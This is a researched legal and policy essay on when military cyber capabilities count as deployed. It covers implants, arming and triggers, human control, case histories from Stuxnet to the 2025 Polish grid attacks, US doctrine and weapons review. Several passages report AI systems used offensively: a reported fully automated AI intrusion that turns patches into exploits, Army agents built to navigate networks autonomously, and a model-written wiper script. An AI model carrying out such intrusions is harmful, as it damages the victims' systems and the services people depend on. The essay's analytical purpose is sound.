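# Control of military cyber capabilities: when a capability counts as deployed, and who is responsible for it

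## What a military cyber capability is, and why the moment of deployment matters

A military cyber capability is software, together with the access and know-how to use it, that lets armed forces produce an effect on a computer system or on whatever the system controls. The United States, Australia and several European states are building such capabilities, and states agree that international law applies to what they do with them. Most of that law developed around physical weapons. Its duties begin with events such as "use", "attack" or "deployment", and it is often hard to say when these have occurred with software.

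When an officer orders a missile launch, a crew carries it out, and minutes later the missile has hit or missed and no longer exists. Whether a rule refers to "deployment", "use" or something similar, the launch is usually close enough. A cyber operation can take much longer. A government may approve it one month, and its operators may get into the target network the next. They may leave a small program there for half a year, add the destructive part when war looks likely, and start it weeks later, while copies in other networks keep running. Cyber operations may continue even after a peace deal. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*, quotes an official who, despite a preliminary deal with Iran, called them "definitely part of warfare that keeps going".

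### The parts of a capability

The parts of a cyber capability can reach the target at different times, so it helps to name them separately. Access is a way into the target system that the operator can use again, such as a stolen password, an unrepaired flaw or a supplier whose updates the target trusts. An implant is software that the operator leaves in the system to keep that access or wait for instructions. The payload is the part that produces the intended effect, such as wiping disks or changing the speed of a motor. A trigger starts the payload, and it can be a command, a date or a condition, such as the presence of a particular model of controller. Arming means setting the payload so that the trigger will work. The command channel is the link through which the operator sends instructions, extracts data and can try to cancel the operation.

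Some capabilities lack one or more of these parts. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that came to light in 2010 after damaging about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, had command servers, but the plant was not on a network. Haataja explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that Stuxnet's makers therefore had to build every function into the code beforehand. An operator with no channel to the program makes the last decision before it reaches its target, but an operator who has one can postpone nearly everything. An implant can sit in a network with no payload, and the operator may deliver one later or never. A missile, by contrast, travels with its warhead. It is also in only one place at a time, whereas the same software can run on a single system or on many at once.

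The same access to a computer system can be used for spying, disruption or destruction. Spying copies data and leaves the system working, disruption stops or slows it for a time, and destruction permanently wipes data or uses the machinery that the computer runs to break things and hurt people. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives the example of hospitals, where people may die if an operation disables medical devices or cuts the power. The three differ in their payload and the operator's intention, and a defender who finds an implant may not learn either. The law of armed conflict is part of the reason for the overlap, because a commander who has to verify a target and estimate the harm to civilians needs a map of the network, and making that map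 may require breaking in.

Official language can make the distinction even less clear. Biddle's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme of US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's hacking and network defence. According to the documents, "neutralizing" a threat can mean shutting it down fully, shutting it down temporarily, or erasing it from the targeted system. Approving an operation to "neutralize" something therefore does not specify whether the effect should be temporary or permanent.

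### Development, deployment, activation and use

For ordinary weapons, the terms "development", "deployment" and "use" have fairly settled meanings. Development means designing, building and testing a weapon. Deployment means moving a weapon or a force to a place from which it could act, and use means firing the weapon. A navy that sends a ship to a strait has deployed it, even if the ship comes home without firing.

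Activation matters for weapons that do part of their work unattended. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) places it at the point where the system no longer needs a person in order to select and strike targets, and argues that an attack with such a weapon begins there too. ("Attack" is a legal term here. It means an act of violence against the adversary, which is much narrower than the "cyberattack" of news reports.)

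The landmine is an old example of such a weapon and probably the closest physical equivalent to planted code. Soldiers lay it and walk away, and someone's footstep sets it off later. States have already had to decide when legal rules start to apply to mines. The ICRC points out that under a treaty protocol on mines, several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the time a mine is laid. The analogy is limited because a laid mine is ready to explode, while an implant may only provide access to a system.

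"Deploy" can correctly refer to several different moments. Software engineers use it to mean installing a program where it will run, so for them an implant is deployed on the day it is installed in the target, whatever happens afterwards. A staff officer might date deployment from the day the unit received the tool, or the day a commander assigned it to a mission. A lawyer might not consider the tool deployed until it has an effect.

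Policy texts mostly list development, deployment and use together without distinguishing them. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, summarises calls for human control over the "development, deployment and use" of autonomous weapons but does not say where one stage ends and the next begins. The ICRC paper mostly refers to "development and use", but its opening sentence calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts. In that sentence, deployment evidently means use.

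Definitions of "cyber operation" also vary. O'Meara (2025), in *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, defines it as the employment of cyber capabilities to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace, which would include covert reconnaissance of a foreign network in peacetime. The ICRC counts only operations that serve as means or methods of warfare. A rule about "cyber operations" could therefore begin to apply months earlier under O'Meara's definition than under the ICRC's.

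Nobody has settled exactly when a weapon counts as deployed, because physical weapons created little need to. Various terms cover the stages of a physical weapon's life, and a factory, a forward base and an explosion are hard to confuse. The stages are harder to distinguish with software, because installing, arming and triggering it may each take only a few keystrokes at the same desk.

The other reason is institutional. When Vignard wrote, diplomats discussed autonomous weapons and cyber security in separate meetings, and almost nobody attended both. Outside experts and campaigners spoke at the talks on autonomous weapons, which dealt at length with weapon reviews and human control. The cyber talks were closed meetings of 15 to 25 states, and neither subject came up. The US Defense Department also kept the two fields separate, expressly excluding cyber systems from its 2012 directive on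 autonomy in weapons. Vignard, relying on people familiar with the drafting, calls this a pragmatic decision, because cyber raised special issues that would have delayed a text the department urgently needed for robotic systems.

### Duties that depend on timing

At least five duties depend on timing. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must carry out a legal review before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to check whether it can lawfully be used. People who plan or decide upon an attack must take precautions by verifying the target, limiting harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it proves unlawful. Military rules commonly require a superior to approve certain operations, and the approval must come before the step it covers. Some legislatures, including the US Congress, require notice of certain operations within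 a set period after a defined event. After harm occurs, investigators and courts try to establish who decided what, and what that person could have foreseen at the time.

Probably no single date would serve all five. A legal review does the most good early, while engineers can still change the design. Precautions must be based on current information, since a server that carried only military traffic in spring may be carrying a hospital's records by autumn. If a legislature must be notified only when an operation causes damage, implants can sit in foreign networks for years without any legislator hearing of them, but if it must be notified at first access, legislators will receive many notices about operations that come to nothing. The choice of date also affects the balance of power, because an agency that can define deployment for itself has an obvious reason to choose a late date.

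### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Autonomy makes it harder to say when a capability was deployed, because it changes when people make their last decision. Haataja calls a system autonomous if it can work towards its goal in its surroundings "without direct or real-time human control". On this view, autonomy is a form of control that people exercise in advance, when they write the instructions and set the goal. An autonomous cyber capability therefore carries out its steps without a person approving each one. It need not contain any AI. Many firewalls are autonomous in this sense, because they allow or block traffic by preset criteria, usually without the user noticing.

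Writers on the subject usually distinguish three arrangements: a human approves each act ("in the loop"), supervises and can step in ("on the loop"), or is absent once the system has started ("out of the loop"). Haataja warns that such fixed categories are often too simple. One function of a program may run on its own while another needs human approval, and the balance can change during a mission. For example, a NATO research group outlined a defensive program for a drone that would hunt down hostile code mostly by itself when jamming cut the drone off from its operators, but could be closely supervised at other times.

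Supervision can also be nominal. Vignard observed in 2017 that automated defences already responded to threats too fast for people to watch or control in real time, and asked at what point an "automated" response becomes an autonomous one. Her answer is that machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from data, will separate autonomous weapons from merely automated ones. Haataja rejects that test and counts a scripted program as autonomous if it runs without real-time control. Haataja's definition is more useful for questions of timing, since the operator loses real-time control at the moment of release whether a worm is scripted or learning. Vignard's test still matters for precautions and blame, because whether a program learns affects how well the operator could have predicted what it would do next.

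In 2016, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA gave an early indication of how much a machine could decide. Rival systems defended their own software and attacked one another's, with no human help once play began. The winner, Mayhem, chose which of its own flaws to patch, which opponents to attack, and what to attack them with. AI agents, which are AI models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, have since extended this kind of automation beyond contests.

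The degree of human supervision largely determines when the last human decision is made. If a person approves each act, that decision comes just before the effect. If a person only supervises, the last chance to decide is the last moment when they could intervene, and at machine speed they may have no time to do so. If nobody is watching, the last decision is to release the capability, and any human judgement the law requires must come before then. The ICRC holds that people remain legally responsible in every case, so people must make these judgements. It remains unclear how much a person can usefully judge, on the day of release, about the state of a network three months later.

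### Reported use up to late 2026

Legal scholars who wrote about autonomous cyber capabilities before 2025 knew of no public report of one being used in an armed conflict. That claim depends a good deal on how such capabilities are defined. Under Haataja's broad definition, a self-spreading worm that a state released in wartime would count even if it used no AI.

A more recent case adds to the record but does not overturn the older statement. On 16 November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system compares the code of widely used programs before and after their makers publish a fix, infers the flaw from the difference, writes code to exploit it, and runs that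 code against systems. Data on the hackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but named no group or state. The case is good evidence that an unattended intrusion can succeed, but it does not show that an armed force has carried one out in war.

States and groups linked to them are moving in the same direction. Cybersecurity Dive reported in September 2026 that Google had found both state-linked and criminal groups building AI into their attack frameworks. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents that Biddle obtained describe agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures", mainly for offensive missions, but the documents were written for potential contractors and the programme they describe was still in development. Elsewhere in the US Army, people keep more control, at least officially.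 TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* (2026) reports that agents already do specialised cyber work under human supervision, and that commanders decide which operational risks to leave to machines. None of these accounts describes an autonomous capability being used in an armed conflict.

That silence is weak evidence, because armed forces seldom publicise their cyber operations and an outsider who recovers hostile code cannot easily tell whether a person approved each step. In the November case, a configuration file that the hackers had left behind helped Google's analysts. It included instructions on where to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation".

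## The stages of a cyber operation, and which of them could count as deployment

The stages of a cyber operation can be far apart. In an invented example, State A wants to be able to disable State B's military rail network, and its operation runs for 260 days.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | State A's tool passes legal review |
| 30 | A superior approves access to the rail network |
| 45 | Operators get in through a software supplier |
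| 60 | They place an implant in the rail network |
| 190 | War begins |
| 200 | The operators arm the payload |
| 230 | They trigger it |
| 231 | A copy disables a hospital in State C |
| 260 | The last copy is gone |

The implant sits in the rail network for 170 days before the operators trigger the payload, and for the first 130 of those days there is no war. At some point after the legal review, State A also has to hand the tool to the unit that will use it. The example leaves open whether the copy in the hospital came with the supplier's software or spread by itself from the railway.

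### Nine candidate moments

Whoever controls a cyber command's stock of tools decides when to release one to a unit. That person may have a type of equipment in mind but no particular network, and can take the tool back at any time. If release counted as deployment, State A might have deployed its tool before anyone chose the railway. Some payloads are more specific, though. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022), a security company's analysis of a failed attempt to cut power in Ukraine, reports that the malware had the addresses of eight devices written into it, so the attackers would have had to rebuild it for each new victim. A unit can receive a tool like that only after someone has chosen and studied the target.

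An approval records who gave it and when, which makes it useful to investigators. The person who gives it can cancel the operation with a single order, but may have to rely on intelligence from outside the network because the operators are not inside yet. The approval on day 30 covers only access, which could lead to sabotage, spying or no further action. *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the joint doctrine issued by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, states that the authorities planners need may vary with the phase of the operation.

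On day 45 the operators decide how and when to enter the rail network, within the limits of their orders. They still know little about the network because they have to enter it to learn more. The first system they enter belongs to a supplier. They can leave that system, but they cannot take back any software the supplier has already sent to its customers.

On day 60, State A installs an implant, the first thing it leaves inside the target itself. A software engineer would call this deployment. The operators now learn more about the network each week. They can usually delete the implant while their command channel works, although a defender may already have a copy. State A may not yet have decided whether to use the implant for spying or for sabotage, so a rule that treated every implant as a deployed weapon would cover a great deal of ordinary espionage.

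Arming probably changes the situation more than any other step, because from then on the payload can do harm without State A delivering anything further. A commander would normally decide whether to arm it, using the best information the operation has produced. In the example, that information is 30 days old by the time the payload starts. State A can disarm the payload as long as it can still reach it. If the trigger is a date or a condition and the command channel fails, arming is the last decision a human makes.

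When the trigger is a command, someone decides on day 230 whether to set off the payload and can check the network just beforehand. When it is a date, the person who set the date has already decided. When it is a condition, such as a machine reaching a certain state, the victim's own staff may set off the payload by doing their normal work. Once the payload starts, an operator with a working channel may have seconds to stop it, or hours if it works slowly.

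The effect requires no separate decision and may come weeks after the trigger. The attackers do not always see it. Whether they can undo it depends on the payload. An operator who has blocked a signalling server may be able to unblock it, but cannot restore one whose disks the payload has wiped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also distinguish effects that friendly forces can recall from those they cannot, and warn that the second kind may carry a higher risk of retaliation and need more coordination.

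The software spreads to the hospital because someone gave it the ability to copy itself, or chose a supplier with customers abroad. That person may never have heard of the hospital. By day 231 State A can do nothing about the harm, and may learn of it from the news.

State A also has only partial control over removal. It can delete the copies it can reach, but other people have to find the rest on their own machines. Removal cannot be the start of deployment, though it could be the end. If deployment is a period, State A's tool was deployed in the rail network from day 60 until someone removed it there, and most of that period was peacetime.

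Implanting, arming and triggering are the strongest candidates for deployment. Before the implant, State A has left nothing in the rail network, and after the trigger there is usually little left to decide. The best candidate of the three is arming if a date or condition will start the payload, and triggering if a person will. Legal duties may arise at other points, and the legal status of planted code that has not yet acted is a separate, disputed question.

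ESET uses "deploy" for two of these stages in a single report. It writes that the attackers in Ukraine "made an attempt to deploy" their program against electrical substations, but that the program "was deployed" once the file was on a computer.

### Real operations, stage by stage

Investigators can often tell, at least roughly, when the attackers entered the system, built the payload and caused the damage, but they can seldom find out who approved the operation or when.

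The operation against Iran's Natanz enrichment plant took years and several versions of Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, analyses the oldest version recovered. Its command servers were registered in November 2005, and a sample reached a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. This version was designed to close valves on the centrifuges. It first checked for a particular family of controllers and for equipment labels that matched the layout at Natanz, including the expected number of centrifuges at each stage. It then waited about 30 days, until enrichment was running steadily.

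Stuxnet 0.5 also had built-in end dates. It stopped contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 but kept spreading until 4 July, so for almost six months it could infect new machines without reporting back. Ending the spread did not by itself remove the copies already in place. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether this version did any damage. They suspect it did not fully achieve its purpose, because the attackers later switched to changing the speed of the centrifuges.

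The later versions are easier to trace because each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, used those records to find the starting points. The attackers compiled one version (turned its source code into a working program) on 22 June 2009, and it infected a computer at the first target organisation 12 hours later. More releases followed in the spring of 2010. Ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, led to about 12,000 infections that the researchers could trace. By the end of September 2010, they had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers and seen connections from infected machines in more than 155 countries.

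Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, dated the replacement of the broken centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010, and noted that more were replaced than normal breakage would explain. If the June 2009 version of Stuxnet was responsible, the damage came roughly half a year after the first infection.

Hackers have tried to cut Ukraine's electricity at least three times, and people played a different part each time. The first attempt, on 23 December 2015, left about 225,000 customers of three companies without power for several hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, concludes that weak defences would have let the attackers stay inside the companies' networks for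 six months or more beforehand. Malware helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery, but it could not have caused the outage. The attackers caused it by operating the control systems remotely, much as the companies' own staff would, so there was no payload for the outage that anyone could have armed.

In December 2016 a program called Industroyer blacked out part of Kyiv. It was set to activate on 17 December, the day of the outage, so whoever set the date had decided in advance when to attack.

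Investigators can date the last steps of the April 2022 attempt most closely. CyberScoop reported that the attackers first compromised the energy company in February, the month Russia invaded. According to ESET, they compiled Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 program, on 23 March. On 8 April, at 15:02 universal time, an operator scheduled it to run at 16:10, so arming and trigger were 68 minutes apart. The attackers had also scheduled a second program to erase Industroyer2's traces at 16:20. Ukrainian defenders, working with ESET, foiled the attack.

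NotPetya, which broke out in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, came through a software supplier, as in the invented example. The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting program, and tampered with at least three of its updates, on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The updates gave them access to customers' computers, and in June they used that access to send out NotPetya. It made computers unusable and copied itself through company networks far beyond Ukraine, including those of the Danish shipping company Maersk. For a customer that installed the April update, 74 days passed between access and effect. US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included Industroyer and NotPetya.

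In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they describe as sponsored by the Chinese state, had kept access to some American infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt the operators' services in a crisis, mainly because its choice of targets made little sense for spying. Nobody has publicly reported a destructive payload. The group relied heavily on stolen accounts and on tools already present in the networks, so in some places there may not have been an implant. A rule that dates deployment from the implant would miss such cases, even though an operator with a working password can be just as ready to act.

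The attackers who hit Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 prepared at different times for different sites but struck them all on the same day. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, they hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At some of the farms they had changed the settings of a control computer on 8 December, and at others they had scanned the network and tried logins on Christmas Day. On 29 December they disabled equipment that linked the farms to the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity.

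Suspicious activity at the large heating plant had begun by the spring of 2025, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the December attackers were behind it. The program they used to destroy data has a compilation date of 26 December. When they ran it three days later, the plant's security software halted it on more than 100 machines. The attackers compiled a modified version that same afternoon and tried again, without success. Compilation dates are easy to forge, but these fit the order of events. Part of the tool's development therefore took place after its first use, which fits poorly with any scheme in which development, deployment and use follow one another.

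The attackers also reached a smaller heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces their route from a wind farm through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both sites. They explored the plant's network from 18 to 25 December. On 29 December they became active there at about 5:30 a.m., and at around 7 a steam turbine stopped. The plant's operators at first blamed a contractor. They began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers left at around 10:10 and disabled the devices they had come through, which destroyed many of the records. The plant's customers did not lose heat or electricity.

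Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks, even with this much detail about their timing. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska attributes them to a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute them, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

| Operation | First known access | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
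| Stuxnet, 2009 version | 23 June 2009, at an organisation with a presence in Iran | Probably late 2009 or early 2010 | Roughly half a year |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Possibly mid-2015 or earlier | 23 December 2015 | Possibly six months or more |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Uncertain | 17 December 2016 | Uncertain |
| Ukraine, 2022 | February 2022 | Planned for 8 April 2022, but foiled | About six to nine weeks |
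| NotPetya | 14 April 2017, through the first known tampered update | 27 June 2017 | 74 days |
| Volt Typhoon | At least five years before February 2024 in some networks | No known destructive effect | Still open |
| Poland, large heating plant | Spring 2025, if the attackers were the same | 29 December 2025, mostly blocked | About seven to nine months |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | 8 December 2025 or earlier | 29 December 2025 | At least 21 days |
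| Poland, smaller heating plant | About 18 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | About 11 days |

The access dates are the earliest that investigators found, so the real intervals may be longer. In the invented example, the trigger comes 185 days after entry at the supplier, which is close to the intervals in the Stuxnet and 2015 cases.

### Staging, persistence and distribution

Three features of these operations make it hard to choose a single moment, and each would cause trouble without the other two.

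When an operation runs in stages, different people make different decisions at different times. The superior who approves access on day 30 does not decide to disable anything, and the commander who has the payload armed on day 200 may have had no say in the choice of supplier. The NotPetya attackers gained access in April and used it to send the destructive program in June. The code can also change between stages. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 could fetch new code from its servers and pass it between machines on a network with no internet connection, so the program that acted could differ from the one that first got in. Even if State A's tool had stayed on one computer and disappeared once it had worked, several decisions could still count as deployment.

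Suppose that one commander makes every decision on one day, but the payload stays in place afterwards. The date of the decisions then settles little, because the payload can still act after the facts behind them have changed. The railway may start carrying refugees, the war may end, and the commander may lose the channel needed to call the payload off. An end date is proposed as a safeguard because it limits how long this can go on, but Stuxnet 0.5 shows that much depends on which of the program's functions stop on that date. By contrast, CERT Polska found that the program at the large Polish plant had no means of restarting after a reboot and no link to a command server. It therefore could not stay in place for months, but its operators also could not order it to stop.

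Copies of a distributed capability can be at different stages, and in different countries, at the same time. On day 230 the copy in the rail network has run, while the one that will disable the hospital has not. Even a capability's location can be hard to determine. Stuxnet 0.5 had a target in Iran, but commercial hosting companies in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand ran its command servers. In the 2022 attack on Ukraine, the attackers set one of their data-destroying programs to run at 14:58 universal time on every machine it spread to. Copies that share a start time still have their own dates of entry, and the person who set the time may not know which machines they reached.

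### Which delays are chosen

Some delay is unavoidable because cyber operations take time to prepare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to allow time to find the correct target, develop access to it, confirm their authority, coordinate with other agencies, and verify that the capability matches the target. They add that access good enough to collect information may not be good enough to create an effect. Falliere and colleagues estimated that a full development cycle for Stuxnet may have taken six months and five to ten core developers, who would have needed a replica of the plant's control equipment to test their code. The E-ISAC and SANS analysts considered long reconnaissance a stronger capability of the 2015 attackers than any of their tools, and the strongest they had.

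The Polish case gives some idea of how much time attackers need. The attackers stopped a turbine at the smaller plant about 11 days after reaching its network, and they spent a week of that time exploring. They failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, probably because they had not learned enough about them. Still, if 11 days were enough to stop a turbine, the longer waits at other sites were probably at least partly a choice. The attackers may have wanted to hit every site at once, or to strike during the snow and cold just before New Year.

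Other delays seem even more deliberate. In April 2022 the payload was ready when the operator scheduled it, and nothing in ESET's account suggests a technical reason for the 68 minutes before it ran. Volt Typhoon's five years of access is far longer than the preparation in any of the other cases. If the US agencies are right about the group's purpose, it is waiting for a political event. In the invented example, State A could presumably have armed its payload well before day 200, but held back because there was no war.

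States have a good reason to wait, because using a capability can reveal how it works and spoil it for later missions. They also have a reason not to wait too long, because a routine upgrade to the target could break the capability or change what it does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that developers build capabilities on assumptions about the target, which can be as detailed as a software version or a device's serial number. Operators who wait therefore have to keep checking the target, and somebody could call the operation off at each check. The 30-day wait in Stuxnet 0.5, by contrast, served a technical purpose. The program itself checked whether the conditions were right, and nobody had to confirm the attack when the wait ended.

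Technical delays may also be getting shorter. CERT Polska believes a language model probably wrote part of the data-destroying script that the attackers used against the Polish manufacturer. The attackers apparently wanted a method faster than overwriting whole files, but the one they got was much slower. Although AI was far from running the campaign by itself, the case suggests that building a payload may soon take up little of the time between access and effect.

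### Where US doctrine divides preparation from attack

US joint doctrine explicitly defines when preparation becomes attack. The latest public edition is from 2018. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) reported that the December 2022 revision is unclassified but available only to people with a Defense Department access card.

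The 2018 text classifies operators' actions by their effects. "Cyberspace exploitation" covers all actions in foreign or third-party networks that do not create an attack effect. It includes spying, gaining and keeping access, and "positioning cyberspace capabilities to facilitate follow-on actions". "Cyberspace attack" means creating "noticeable denial effects", so that the target system works less well, stops temporarily or stops permanently. It also includes manipulating data so that something fails in the physical world. Slowing down a website would qualify, so this definition of "attack" is broader than the one in the law of armed conflict.

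By this test, State A is engaged in exploitation when it enters the supplier's system and places the implant, and its attack begins when the payload is triggered on day 230. The passage on exploitation does not mention arming, but arming would also count as exploitation under the wording of the definitions, because an armed payload does not deny anyone anything until it starts. The line between exploitation and attack therefore falls so late that an implant that only copies timetables is in the same category as a payload set to stop every train next Tuesday.

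The doctrine partly makes up for this by also classifying whole missions by the commander's intent. Any mission in foreign networks that is not meant to defend friendly ones against an actual or imminent threat is an "offensive cyberspace operation", and it needs a properly coordinated military order even if the operators never get beyond exploitation. If State A followed US doctrine, it would have been conducting an offensive operation on day 60 without having attacked anyone. A government could accurately use either description, whichever suited it.

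State B could not apply the intent test, because it would not know what State A intended. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that they face the same problem with their own adversaries. They use the neutral term "malicious cyberspace activity" for what others do, and call it an attack once they know it has had noticeable denial effects. On that approach, Volt Typhoon's known conduct would be exploitation, and so would all the activity CERT Polska found that dated from before 29 December.

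Analysts who work for defenders have drawn a similar line. In the model that E-ISAC and SANS applied to the 2015 outage, a successful intrusion completes the first stage but is not yet an attack on the control system. The attackers must still complete a second stage, which ends with an effect on the machinery. The distinction was drawn both by people planning operations and by people trying to stop them, which is evidence that it is workable. Neither group was trying to decide who is responsible for what happens later.

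One practical drawback of relying on noticeable effects is that people may notice them late. The doctrine requires only that users notice an attack "either immediately or eventually", and states that a manipulated network may seem to work normally until something physical goes wrong. Stuxnet 0.5 was built to create that appearance by recording normal readings from the plant and replaying them while it closed the valves. The engineers at Natanz could at best have dated such an attack afterwards, by working back from broken machines.

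The doctrine does use the word "deployment", but to mean sending people somewhere, as with any other troops. The 2022 revision defines "expeditionary cyberspace operations" as those that require the deployment of cyberspace forces in the physical world.

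## Legal review of a cyber tool before it is used

Legal review normally comes before the other duties that depend on timing, and State A completes it on day 1. The duty comes from Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its employment in some or all circumstances. (A means of warfare is roughly a weapon with its associated equipment, and a method is a way of fighting.)

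None of the four points is deployment, and the reviewer has to imagine the employment that Article 36 mentions, so a state cannot put off the review by arguing that it has not deployed the tool yet. The wording still allows some delay, because a state can treat the four points as stages that each need a review or as alternative occasions for a single one, as the weapons review specialists Tattersall and Copeland explain in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). Most states carry out only a final review.

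Article 36 binds the states that have joined the Protocol, and the United States has not. Other states have a similar duty only if customary law imposes one, and customary law arises from what states do and accept as binding. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an international expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the position that it does. Its Rule 110 requires every state to ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. The experts could not agree on whether this duty also covers methods of warfare, or whether it begins during development. According to Biller and Schmitt's *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (2019), the prevailing view is that states must review at least means of warfare before fielding them. A state outside the Protocol may therefore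 be able to wait until its tool is ready before reviewing it.

### What reviewers ask

Reviewers do not have to consider every possible misuse. In practice, states consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" and then ask whether any treaty or customary rule specifically bans it. Tattersall and Copeland found no specific ban on autonomous cyber capabilities, although a state might decide that some of them resemble booby traps, which a treaty restricts. Older bans can also apply. Costa Rica took the position in 2023 that the ban on poison covers a cyber operation expected to poison a water supply, according to *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, an online legal guide from NATO CCDCOE.

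The rule most likely to bar a cyber tool is the one against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon can break this rule if its users cannot aim it at a specific military target, or cannot limit its effects once it is there. Biller and Schmitt give the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War as an example of the first problem and a long-lasting chemical that drifts with the wind as an example of the second. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* gives the cyber example of a destructive virus whose programmers let it spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems.

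Spreading does not by itself make a tool indiscriminate. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that a tool could enter through a flaw common to many computers and still pass legal review, if its payload affects only lawful targets. Stuxnet spread around the world, but the damage attributed to it was confined to centrifuges at Natanz. Tattersall and Copeland let each state decide whether dormant copies on other people's machines are an effect the reviewer must weigh.

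Reviewers also ask whether a weapon causes combatants unnecessary suffering and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The question of suffering seldom matters for cyber tools because they seldom injure anyone. Favourable answers to all these questions clear the tool for its expected use, but a particular attack with it can still be unlawful, just as it is unlawful to shoot a civilian with an approved rifle.

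### Whether code can be a weapon

Lawyers disagree about whether computer code can be a weapon or means of warfare. The Tallinn experts thought that code used or designed to injure people or damage objects could qualify, and they counted some losses of function as damage. Boothby (2013) had also treated the injurious or damaging effect as the critical factor for every weapon in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*.

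Biller and Schmitt reject this view, even though Schmitt directed the Tallinn project. They looked for a feature that all accepted weapons share, and concluded that a weapon must directly cause injury or damage, with no other device or action in between. They ruled out a transfer of energy as the shared feature because biological weapons work without one, and immediate harm because radiation may take years to make someone ill. In their view, code does not cause harm directly, because it only gives instructions to the machine that does. They apply this even to code that erases data, since the target computer does the erasing.

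One argument is that code can never be a weapon or means of warfare, although a cyber operation can be a method. Its supporters compare malicious code to a false message from an air traffic controller, who tells a pilot with a faulty altimeter that the aircraft is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon. If this argument is right, states outside Additional Protocol I would probably have no legal duty to review code. States that have joined would review categories of technique, such as setting up decoy computers that infect intruders, but not each piece of code.

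The comparison with the pilot is the weakest part of the argument. A pilot can doubt a message and check it, but an industrial controller carries out any valid command it receives. Tattersall and Copeland do not try to settle the dispute, but they describe malware as directly altering the physical state of parts of the target device, if only on an atomic scale.

Biller and Schmitt's distinction between malware and biological weapons is also open to question. They argue that a virus harms the body without the body having to act, whereas malware needs the target to act. But a biological virus can reproduce only by using the machinery of the cells it infects, which is similar to how malware uses a computer's processor. Fidler examined the comparison in a response to their article. Defense One's *Should Cyber Arms Be Treated Like Bioweapons?* (2019), which carried his response, called the analogy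 useful but inexact.

States' own statements carry more weight than any of these analogies because states make the law. A reply to Schmitt on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, points out that most published government positions refer to "cyber means and methods of warfare". The governments do not explain how to tell means from methods, but their wording suggests that they would classify cyber tools case by case. Australia's review guide defines a weapon as a device "whether tangible or intangible". Austria went further in 2024 by expressly including software among the means of warfare and calling for Article 36 reviews of new cyber weapons. Biller and Schmitt's position is coherent, but so far it seems to be a minority view.

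### Review rules in the US armed services

A state can avoid the dispute over whether cyber capabilities are weapons by requiring legal review of them either way. A 2018 US Air Force instruction states that they are not weapons but still requires lawyers to review them at the earliest possible stage of development and before the service acquires them. The requirement covers any device, program or script meant to "deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate" an adversary's information, systems or networks, so even a short script that blocks a server for ten minutes would need a review.

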